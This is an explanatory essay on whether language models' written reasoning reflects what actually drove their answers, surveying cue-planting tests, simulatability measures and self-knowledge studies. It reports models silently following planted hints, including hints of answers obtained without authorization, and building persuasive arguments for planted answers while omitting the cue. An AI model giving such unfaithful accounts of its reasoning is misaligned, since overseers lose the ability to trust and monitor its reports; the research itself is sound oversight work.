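# Can a language model's stated reasons match its actual reasons without introspection?

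## What does it mean for a model's stated reasons to match its actual ones?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain their answers. A model that suggests a diagnosis, for example, can list the symptoms that support it. Those symptoms may not have decided the diagnosis, because the model generates the list the way it generates any other text and can produce a convincing list even when something else decided the diagnosis. Hase and Potts (2026) note in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that people, and now other AI models, read a model's written reasoning to look for safety problems. They learn little from that reasoning if it has no bearing on what the model does.

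Miles Turpin proposed one remedy in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), a blog post accompanying his research paper on the same problem. He suggested, with some doubt, that a model might learn which features of a question sway its answers and report them without being able to observe its own processing.

Suppose a user asks a model which city is further north, (A) Rome or (B) New York, and adds, "I think it's B, but I'd like your view." The model writes that New York has long, snowy winters while Rome has a mild Mediterranean climate, and it answers B. When the user asks the same question without the guess, the model compares latitudes, about 42 degrees for Rome and a little under 41 for New York, and correctly answers A. The user's guess changed the model's answer but doesn't appear in its explanation.

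The passage about winters is a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It gives the climate as the model's stated reason. A model can also state a reason in an explanation it writes after the answer. An actual reason is a feature whose removal or change would have changed the output, which researchers can show by running the model again. Here the actual reason is the user's guess. A cue is a feature of the input that may sway the answer, and a counterfactual test compares the outputs with and without the cue.

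In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers depended on cues such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. At first they removed the cue and checked whether the answer changed. This test is uninformative when the model happens to give the suggested answer without the cue as well, so for their evaluation they compared two prompts whose cues pointed to different options and checked whether the answer followed the cue. The definition can also miss reasons when two cues agree. If the user's guess and a leaked answer key both pointed to New York, removing either one alone might change nothing, and neither would then count as an actual reason.

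An explanation is faithful if it names the actual reasons, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to stop conflating the two. Their worst case is a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argued that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. A geography teacher can see that the winters argument is weak, but cannot tell from the text whether that argument produced the answer.

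An explanation can be useful without matching a system's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon get better at judging whether to trust an answer, but they would learn nothing about how the system decides.

Faithfulness is also distinct from good judgement. A model that writes "I chose New York because you suggested it" has given a poor reason faithfully. Hase and Potts say explicitly that they do not mind which evidence a model relies on, so long as the reasoning text shows it. They also require that the model not claim an influence that was absent. If the user had suggested Rome, and the model would have answered Rome anyway, crediting the user would be unfaithful.

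Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would find a strictly faithful explanation, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes, so they asked for graded measures instead. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on proxies that may capture different aspects of faithfulness and can disagree with one another. Turpin said that passing his own cue test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might mention the user's guess and still omit another influence that the test did not vary.

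### Turpin's breakdown

When a model reasons before it answers, Turpin proposed, the reason for the answer divides into two parts: (A) the written explanation, and (B) whatever made the model write that explanation. Readers see only A. (His letters have nothing to do with the options in the quiz question, so the two answers will go by their cities from now on.)

In the example, the winters argument does lead to New York. Anyone who accepted it would give the same answer, and in that sense the explanation is part of the cause. But the model had the latitudes available, and it wrote about winters instead because the user had guessed New York. That influence is in B, and it shaped the explanation that then led to the answer.

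A reader of the post asked how this could work when the reasoning comes before the answer. Turpin replied in the comments that the model may form an internal guess at the answer before it writes anything, and that this guess can then shape what it writes. He added that the step that tips an explanation towards the biased answer often comes near the end, after a stretch of normal reasoning. The paper doesn't include this observation. He took it as a sign that the planning was weak, and expected planning to get stronger in better models.

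He also listed a third factor in a footnote, which is that a model can lean towards one answer regardless of its explanation. It might then argue for Rome but answer New York. Turpin thought better models would contradict themselves less, though the leaning would still matter whenever an explanation doesn't single out one answer.

Two ways to make explanations faithful follow from the breakdown, and the first is to shrink B. If the model approached every question about latitude in the same way, regardless of who asked or what they guessed, the guess would not affect its answer. The methods Turpin had in mind include splitting a problem into parts that the model handles separately, and penalising explanations that conflict across contexts. None of this requires the model to know anything about itself. It compares latitudes and answers Rome, and its explanation is faithful because the guess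 no longer influences the answer.

The other route moves reasons from B to A. The guess may still influence the model's answer, but its explanation includes that influence, so the reader can discount the answer accordingly. Turpin described this as improving self-modelling and truthfulness. A self-model is whatever a model has learned, by any means, that lets it predict or describe its own behaviour.

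A model's stated reasons can match its actual ones however it learned them, so a match doesn't require introspection. Introspection means reporting on an internal state or process through a causal link to it, rather than by inference from outside evidence. Stricter definitions also require the model to do better than an outside observer could. Turpin pointed out that a model might identify features that seem to affect its outputs, and try to correct for them, without being able to tell by introspection whether they do. Similarly, an interviewer who has read that first impressions sway interviewers can conclude that they probably sway her, even if she has never noticed it happening. A model that had learned how often users' guesses sway models like itself could likewise write, "Your guess probably pulled me towards New York."

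Such a report applies a general rule to a particular case, and the rule will sometimes be wrong. On a question where the guess made no difference, the model would still report that it did, which fails the second of Hase and Potts's conditions. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about this route is over how far general knowledge can be refined into knowledge of the particular case.

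Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, takes a pessimistic view. He argues that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the model simply runs again and produces more text. If it has no access to the activations and parameters that produced the first output, the second cannot reflect them, and he argues that asking for the answer and explanation in one prompt does not help. He objects that these reports are not grounded, meaning that the internal cause of the behaviour does not produce the description of it. Even if he is right, a report can be accurate without being grounded, as the interviewer's is, and faithfulness as defined above requires only accuracy about which features matter. His argument therefore counts strongly against introspection but much less against self-modelling from outside evidence.

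Turpin was nonetheless less hopeful about this route than about the first. He wrote that good self-modelling could be hard without introspection, and he found it very plausible that introspection has important limits. He was also unsure that his breakdown was the right one. He still worked on the problem, and his 2025 paper with Arditi and colleagues trains models to acknowledge cues and compares that with a method for making them ignore cues.

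### Self-model and truthfulness

The second route requires both of its parts, and either part can fail on its own. In every cell of the table, the user's guess actually determined the answer.

| | Report truthful | Report not truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Self-model accurate (it implies that the user's guess decided the answer) | The model writes, "I chose New York mainly because you suggested it." Stated and actual reasons match. | The model writes about snowy winters, which look better than deference, and leaves the guess out. |
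| Self-model inaccurate (it implies that the climate decided the answer) | The model writes about snowy winters, as its self-model implies. The guess is missing all the same. | The model claims to have compared latitudes, which sounds more rigorous than the climate. |

The top-right and bottom-left cells can contain identical explanations, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which failure produced them. The remedies differ, though, because the first model needs an incentive to report what it already knows, while the second needs to learn what its actual reasons are. In the bottom-right cell, the stated reason can even match the actual one by luck, if a model with a mistaken self-model credits the user out of flattery.

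"Truthfulness" needs pinning down, because writers on AI use it and "honesty" loosely. Turpin moves between the two words in a single post. *Truthful AI* (2021) keeps three properties apart:

- A system is truthful if whatever it states is true.
- It is honest if it believes whatever it states.
- It is undeluded if whatever it believes is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. In this vocabulary, what Turpin calls "truthfulness" is honesty about oneself, and having an accurate self-model means being undeluded about oneself. Other papers define the terms differently. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines honesty as self-knowledge plus the faithful expression of what one knows. That definition covers both being honest and being undeluded, although "self-knowledge" there mostly means a model's grasp of what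 it does and does not know. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers for presenting tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty.

From here on, truthfulness means saying what one's self-model implies rather than something more acceptable. Leaving out a reason that is decisive according to the self-model counts as a breach, though many definitions would not count it as one. Under the definitions in *Truthful AI*, a system that states nothing is trivially both truthful and honest, whatever it believes, and Ren and colleagues score only explicit falsehoods. The model that wrote about winters said nothing false about the user's guess, but the problem is that it didn't mention the guess.

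To call a report untruthful, then, researchers need a way to measure the self-model that doesn't depend on the report. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no working definition when researchers cannot tell what a model believes. Ren and colleagues address this by treating a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief and checking whether it contradicts them under pressure. Researchers could try the same with a self-model by asking the model, in a neutral setting, whether a user's guess would change its answer to a question like this one.

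Their results also suggest that accuracy and honesty do not improve together. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). But these results concern models' beliefs about the world, and the pattern might differ for their beliefs about themselves.

### Why expect a mismatch?

Turpin gave several reasons to expect unfaithful explanations by default. The main one was that training objectives did not explicitly reward a model for correctly reporting why it did something. A model can learn to predict text and get answers right without anyone comparing its explanation with a second run. Ordinary training can be changed, and Hase and Potts have since built an experimental objective that rewards accurate explanations. A second model reads the explanation and tries to predict what the first would answer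 if the cue were removed, and the first model earns a reward if its explanation allows a correct prediction.

Models also learn from human explanations, which, Turpin noted, leave out crucial causes and often misdescribe the thinking behind a decision, because people explain themselves partly to persuade. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also lists justification and persuasion among the purposes of human explanation. Few people who have just deferred to a friend's guess write that they did so, and a model that imitates them will write about the winters instead. The people who wrote the training text also disagree with one another, which Turpin thought might lead a model to behave inconsistently across contexts.

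His remaining worry about training was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and developers train the model to produce responses that get higher ratings. Raters see A but not B. If they prefer the climate argument to "I went along with you", training favours it regardless of what the self-model implies.

Better-informed raters would only partly fix this if a result by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, carries over. They prove that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. As long as the evaluator is right, an agent that reports its beliefs earns the same reward as one that predicts what the evaluator will accept. The theorem concerns questions about an agent's environment, so applying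 it to an agent's own reasons is an extension, though the two cases are closely similar. Raters who rerun the Rome question without the guess can mark the explanation correctly. A model could learn from them to report what sways it, or to report whatever such raters would find by removing the obvious cues. The two policies give the same reports about users' guesses but differ on influences that no rater thinks to remove. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but leaves open how often training would produce the honest policy anyway.

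## How often do stated reasons match actual ones without special training?

Ordinary training could produce faithful explanations most of the time, even though nothing guarantees them. Published estimates of how often stated reasons match actual ones range from almost never to about 90% of the time. Models differ, but much of the range comes from differences in what each test counts as a match, so the figures mean little without their methods.

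### Planted cues

In the standard test, as in the Rome example, researchers plant a cue, find the cases where it changed the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and three co-authors introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they put sample questions before the real one and reordered the options so that the answer to every sample was (A). They used cues like this to push GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers on 13 reasoning tasks, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models often justified the wrong answers, and their explanations systematically left out the cue. On a task about social bias, the models gave answers in line with stereotypes and justified them on other grounds.

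The 36% measures how far the cues moved the answers, not how often the explanations were unfaithful. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) measured faithfulness in two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers planted hints, kept the cases where the model used the hint, and counted how often its reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, such as an answer the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful explanations were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

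More training of the usual kind helped only a little. When Anthropic rewarded an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to hard maths and coding problems, it mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

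Later tests on more models gave much higher figures. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted six kinds of hint in 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted almost none of this variation, but the kind of hint mattered a good deal. (The table leaves out a sixth kind, which reordered the options and had no text for a model to mention.)

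| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

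The models acknowledged social pressure least often and hints that involved breaking rules most often. The hint most similar to a user's guess about Rome and New York is the professor's opinion, which the models acknowledged about half the time.

Young also retested DeepSeek R1 and got 74.8%, where Anthropic had found 39%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The first and last would raise the score without any change in the model, so higher scores in 2026 than in 2025 may not mean that models became more faithful.

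The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on the scoring method. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 responses in three ways. A search for telltale words classed 74.4% as faithful. The same search, with a panel of AI judges for the unclear cases, gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint, gave 69.7%. The gap was much wider for the professor hint, where Young reports that the search and panel classed 97.3% of responses as faithful, compared with 53.9% for Sonnet. Nearly all of these responses seem to have mentioned the professor, but Sonnet judged that only about half openly relied on the professor's opinion. Sonnet's count is closer to faithfulness as defined here, because a response that says "a professor favours B, but let me work it out" mentions the professor without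 disclosing that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

These figures also cover only the chain of thought, which many users never read. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Telling an influence from noise

Cue tests also require researchers to know that the cue changed the answer, which is hard because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose a model answers New York in 30% of runs and Rome in the rest, whether or not the user guesses New York. If researchers run it once without the user's guess and once with it, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that it answers Rome the first time and New York the second. They would then wrongly conclude that the guess changed the answer, and mark the model's explanation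 as unfaithful for not mentioning it.

This problem occurs in real tests. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes questions where a hint seemed to change a Llama model's result, because the model had got them wrong without it. When the model tried them again without the hint, it got 59% of them right. Young used his models' least random setting, which should reduce the problem, but he still ran each question only once without a hint.

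Much of the measured unfaithfulness persists when models answer each question more times. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithfulness without planting anything in the prompts, by comparing a model's answers to pairs of differently phrased questions. For the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithfulness, they then raised the number of responses per question from 20 to 100. On average, 76.52% of the pairs first classed as unfaithful still met the criteria. Roughly a quarter of those cases may have been noise, and the rest look like stable biases that arise in ordinary questions too.

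The newest cue test, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026), corrects for how often models would give the cued answer anyway. It tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model was given 60 graduate-level science questions that it answered correctly at least half the time, with a wrong answer planted in a tag near the question. The main measure is the share of questions on which the model gave the planted answer without acknowledging the tag, minus the share on which it gave that answer with no tag present. For example, a model that silently gave the planted answer on 15 of the 60 questions, and chose the same option on 3 when there was no tag, would score 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

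All eleven models gave the planted answer more often with the tag than without it. The scores for silent following ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5, a recent and very capable model. GPT-5.5 therefore gave a planted wrong answer without acknowledging the source on more than a third of the questions, all of which it was able to answer. How often a model followed the tag didn't predict how often it failed to acknowledge it. Gemini 3 Flash followed the tag most often but was about average at acknowledging it, while GPT-5.5 followed it only moderately often and was the least likely to acknowledge it.

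The same researchers then disguised the planted answer, for example as the result of an arithmetic rule that the model had to work out. Silent following dropped close to zero for most models, and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these harder cues often, but it almost always showed that it was doing so. A likely explanation is that a model has to write out a long calculation to do it, so the reasoning shows where the answer came from. Dhoot and colleagues note that a model may instead become less willing to use a planted answer once it has to reason about it openly. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

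They also tested saved versions of an open model, OLMo-3, from different stages of its training to see when it starts leaving the cue out of its stated reasons. After training on example responses, the model followed the cue most often and was most open about it. It would often work out the right answer, notice that the planted one disagreed, and write that it was giving way. After the next stage, which trains a model towards preferred responses, it followed the cue less often but tended to build an argument for the planted answer and present it as its own. We would expect this pattern if Turpin's worry about raters is right, although the evidence comes from one family of models and one set of questions.

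Most cue tests put the cue in the user's message, which probably overstates how often models' stated reasons match their actual ones. AI agents also take in emails, documents and search results through software tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models could learn the user's political leaning from a short summary or infer it from raw material such as emails. They received this text either in the user's message or through a tool. The researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, rather than only mentioning the user's leaning.

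All 15 models stated that decision less often when the cue came through a tool, even though the text was identical, and less often when they had to infer the leaning. The gap between the two channels ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. The absolute rates are less certain than the gaps. Answers agreed with the cue in 43% to 58% of cases overall, but a model that ignored the cue and took sides anyway would agree with it about half the time, because the test cued both sides of each question equally often. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue, but the cue may still not have influenced some of the answers that didn't state the decision.

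Turpin's caveat that passing a cue test isn't enough to show that a model's stated reasons match its actual ones also applies to these newer versions of the test. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged Young's hints in nine cases out of ten, but that is weak evidence that it would acknowledge influences nobody planted.

### Is leaving out a cue always unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a low score on a cue test doesn't prove much either, because these tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A model's processing is spread across many operations, and any explanation in ordinary language has to compress them. The researchers first reproduced the usual result on three small models, which failed to mention the cue in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then tested those explanations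 in other ways.

One of their tests generates many responses to the same question, keeps those that follow the cue, and asks how likely it is that at least one of *k* responses mentions it. When the cue was the professor's opinion, this probability came close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses. They take this as evidence that the model can report the cue but often leaves it out of any one explanation. But the probability rises quickly with *k* even when few responses mention the cue. If 2 out of 10 responses mention it, a random selection of five will include at least one of them 78% of the time. A user normally reads one response, which in this example would omit the cue four times out of five. For two other kinds of cue, the probability hardly rose with more responses in the small models.

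Their second argument is stronger. They took the reasoning that a model wrote with the cue present, which never mentioned the cue, and gave it back to the model with the original question but without the cue. To use invented numbers, suppose the model gives New York a probability of 10% when it reads the plain question and its own comparison of latitudes. If replacing the latitudes with the argument about winters raises this to 45%, the written argument accounts for 35 points of the effect. If adding the user's guess while keeping the latitudes raises it only to 15%, the guess has a direct effect of 5 points. With the professor's opinion as the cue, Zaman and Srivastava found that the reasoning accounted for a measurable part of the effect in all three small models. The explanation therefore helped produce the answer and wasn't just added after the model had settled on one.

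In this experiment, as in Turpin's breakdown, the cue shapes an explanation that then leads to the answer. The explanation still isn't faithful in the sense used here, because someone who reads about winters won't learn that the user's guess mattered. But the argument is worth reading, because if the guess works through a bad argument, a careful reader can at least see that the argument is bad.

But that depends on how visible the damage to the reasoning is. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes a hint that produces plainly illogical steps, which the same model would reject without the hint, from one whose slight bias builds up mostly without being mentioned. In the second case, every sentence might look reasonable. The paper restarts the model from different points in its reasoning to see where the hinted answer becomes more likely.

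Zaman and Srivastava also report that the AI judge they used to detect mentions of the cue had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so most of the mentions it flagged were false alarms and it missed most of the real ones. They repeated some of their tests using only explanations with no cue-related words, and the findings held. That check doesn't apply to the repeated-sampling result, which counts the mentions that the judge flagged.

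The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that it's unclear why anyone would expect a model to list every factor behind a difficult decision, since there can be a huge number of them and people don't list them all either. The post is also sceptical of experiments that replace a model's reasoning with a corrupted version and check whether the answer follows from it. If someone took control of your voice, made you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then let you finish a sentence about the main language of Paris, you would be right to say "French". But the experimenter would class you as unfaithful because you contradicted the words that came out of your mouth.

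The objection to corrupted reasoning is sound for easy questions, where the model has computed the answer before it writes anything. The point about completeness is also true, but it has less force against cue tests, which don't require a complete list of reasons. They take cases where one particular feature changed the answer and check whether the explanation includes it. A doctor needn't list everything that shaped a diagnosis, but if a drug company's leaflet changed it, the patient would want to know.

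The post also argues that on hard problems, a model needs its written reasoning to carry results from one step to the next, so the text has to contain much of what the model is using. This argument has held up well and fits what Dhoot and colleagues later found with disguised cues. It also suggests that explanations are least reliable on questions like the one about Rome, which a model can answer without working anything out.

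### Predicting a model from its explanation

Cue tests cover only the influences that researchers think to plant. Simulatability, a broader test, measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict how the model will answer altered versions of the question. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, the reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. Hase and Potts's training objective rewards explanations on the same principle.

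Early results were discouraging. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, describe earlier work in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but the convincing ones were no better for predicting what the model would do. They add that readers may predict the model from their own knowledge of the world and ignore the explanation. For example, a reader who knows some medicine would expect age to matter to a medical prediction whether or not the explanation mentioned it.

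Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this by having AI predictors guess twice. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered one. It then does the same with the model's explanation in front of it. The researchers compare the two accuracies using a measure that they call normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

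NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Say a predictor correctly predicts the model's answers to 80 out of 100 altered questions without the explanations and 86 with them. Its errors fall from 20 to 14, so the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, or 30%. If it had gone from 50 correct predictions to 56, the NSG would be only 0.06 / 0.50 = 12%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction with the explanations, zero means they made no net difference, and a negative score means they made the predictions less accurate. Because the score measures net change, the gain of six could come from ten predictions that the explanations corrected and four that they spoiled.

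The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. They took the altered questions from real datasets where possible, choosing ones that differed from the originals in at most two features. Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5% and a rise in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Average NSG was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

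Some of the remaining errors occurred because the models answer inconsistently, so nobody could predict them perfectly. The researchers ran two models many times to find the best possible score, which was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations scored 35.6% for Qwen, a bit less than half of what was possible, and 34.9% for Gemma, under two fifths.

They also counted explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The conference abstract of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls these "egregiously misleading" and puts their rate at 5–15%, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that when the numbers are equal it follows a principle of not taking active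 measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so its stated principle can't have been the whole reason. Cases about protected characteristics weren't typical, however. In the income questions, changes to education and occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes to race, sex and age made little difference.

To test whether a model's own explanations help predictors more than another model's would, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of NSG, even when the outside model was stronger. This small advantage may or may not come from introspection. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations gave an NSG of 35.9%, and the outside models' gave 31.7%. Across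 the five families, the outside models' explanations achieved roughly 90% of the gain, so another competent model could have supplied most of the useful information in these explanations.

One argument for this method is that cue tests may stop working. In a summary of their paper, Mayne and colleagues write that newer models don't fall for planted cues as older ones did, and that Anthropic retired its cue test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results from Dhoot and colleagues suggest that retiring it was premature, since all eleven of their models still followed a simple tag. The two methods also catch different failures. A model's explanations could be helpful on average and still omit the influence a user most needs to know about, and an average gain of 30% wouldn't reveal the omission.

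### Asking a model what would change its answer

A more demanding test is to have the model write the altered question itself. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135. A doctor asks what would have changed the prediction, and the model replies that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. Researchers can check this by giving the model the edited case in a new conversation. The edit is valid if the model's answer changes, and minimal if no smaller edit would have changed it.

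The researchers built three simple datasets about income, house prices and heart disease, each with fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so they could ask a model about every case and find exactly where its answer changed. They tested seven models, the newest from 2025.

When asked for any edit that would change the answer, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was usually far larger than necessary. One task was to say whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a "no" into a "yes", in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That edit changes the answer but reveals almost nothing about how the model decides. On average, the models found the smallest possible edit 2.9% of the time.

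When asked for the smallest edit, the models often made edits too small to change the answer. On the income questions, the share of valid edits fell from 97% to 36% on average. The models found the smallest valid edit 14.9% of the time, and no model found it in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

Noise explains little of this. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. The arithmetic wasn't too hard either, at least for the reasoning models, which could almost always pick the case closest to the original from several options. But in 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own answers. It often wrote as if some other model, which it couldn't examine, would make the decision.

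Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tried telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers. Their six-step plan for the house-price task had the model propose an edit, predict its answer to the edited question, and adjust the edit accordingly. The share of valid edits rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the valid edits overshot by slightly more than before. The model now tried to predict its answers, but the predictions were often wrong. This suggests that the instructions helped little because the model lacked an accurate model of its own behavior. The test covered only one model on one task, and newer models might do better.

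This result is compatible with the gains in predictability because the two tests need different kinds of knowledge. An explanation can help a predictor by getting the direction right, for example that a larger house is more likely to cost over $1.5 million, and anyone who knows about houses could give that explanation. Finding the smallest edit requires knowing the exact size at which this particular model's answer changes, which can't be worked out from knowledge about houses alone.

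## When a model leaves out a reason, does it not know or does it not say?

When DeepSeek-R1 70B proposed edits that failed to change its own answer, it had nothing to gain by getting them wrong, so the natural explanation is that it didn't know which edits would work. It's harder to tell with a model that leaves the user's guess out of its explanation. It may not know that the guess affected its answer, or it may know and write about winters instead because raters prefer that.

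Using the wrong remedy would achieve little. Rewarding candour in a model that has no information about its actual reasons would only train it to sound candid. A better self-model wouldn't help either if the model already has that information but leaves it out of its answers.

If a model knows what influenced its answer but doesn't say, we would expect it to admit the influence when asked directly or rewarded for admitting it, but only in cases where the influence changed its answer. A little training should be enough to produce these admissions, and the effect should carry over to influences the training didn't cover. If the model doesn't know, we would expect it to give wrong reasons even when it has no incentive to hide the right ones. Rewarding admissions would then produce more of them, including false ones.

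It matters most here whether a model admits influence only when a user has swayed it, because an admission alone proves little. The question "Did my guess influence you?" is leading, and a model that always says yes will be right about every user who did sway it.

### Rules that models follow but can't state

The clearest evidence that a model can be unaware of its reasons comes from tasks where it has nothing to hide. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers trained two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks without writing any reasoning, then asked them how they had done it.

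In one task, the model saw a pair of Greek letters and had to name a colour. It had two tables, one matching letters to numbers and the other matching numbers to colours. The rule was to subtract the smaller number from the larger and name the colour for the difference. If alpha was 9, beta was 4 and the colour for 5 was green, the right answer was green. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and both tables changed with every example, so the model couldn't memorise answers and almost certainly had to work out the difference. The researchers designed the task this way so they would know at least one step in the model's actual processing.

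The other tasks were sorting four to eight numbers into increasing order, solving chess puzzles, and playing Hot Square Capture, a game the researchers invented. It uses a four-by-four board, and a piece can capture only from alternate squares, like the dark squares of a chessboard. After training, the researchers asked each model to justify the answer it had just given. For every task except chess, they also asked the model to explain the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given the correct rules, graded the replies.

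The models learned the tasks but generally couldn't give a correct reason for what they did. On chess and Hot Square Capture, their play improved during training but their explanations didn't. They made up rules, such as one that made a move depend on the square between the two pieces. They did better at stating the sorting rule, although they sometimes claimed to be sorting alphabetically.

Even the success with sorting may have been guesswork, since increasing order is the first rule most people would think of. The researchers noticed this problem in a version of the table task that used addition. After training, the model often stated the rule correctly, which would have looked like self-knowledge if they hadn't checked and found that it guessed addition about as often before any training.

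Both models learned to play Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning, but neither could state the rules afterwards, even though they were free to write out their reasoning before each move. That reasoning was incoherent, and gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it didn't know the rules even after it had learned to play.

These results show that a model can follow a rule without being able to state it. They are weaker evidence about the Rome question. The training was so narrow that the models did notably worse when a task changed slightly, such as when they had to insert a number into a sorted list. Long training on chess also damaged their ability to talk coherently about chess, so some of the failures may have little to do with self-knowledge.

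A reader's comment on the study suggests another difference, which is whether a model learns a behaviour as a trait of the character it plays or as a bare pattern. Many people go along with what others think, so a model that defers to users could recognise that type of person and describe itself as one. But no familiar type of person subtracts on seeing two Greek letters. If that's right, a model could know that it defers to users and still be unable to state the table rule.

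### Suspicions that stay out of the text

Evidence that a model knows things it doesn't say comes from its activations, the long lists of numbers that carry information from one stage of processing to the next. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate activations into English. Nobody has a correct translation to compare against, so the researchers judge a description by whether the activation can be rebuilt from it.

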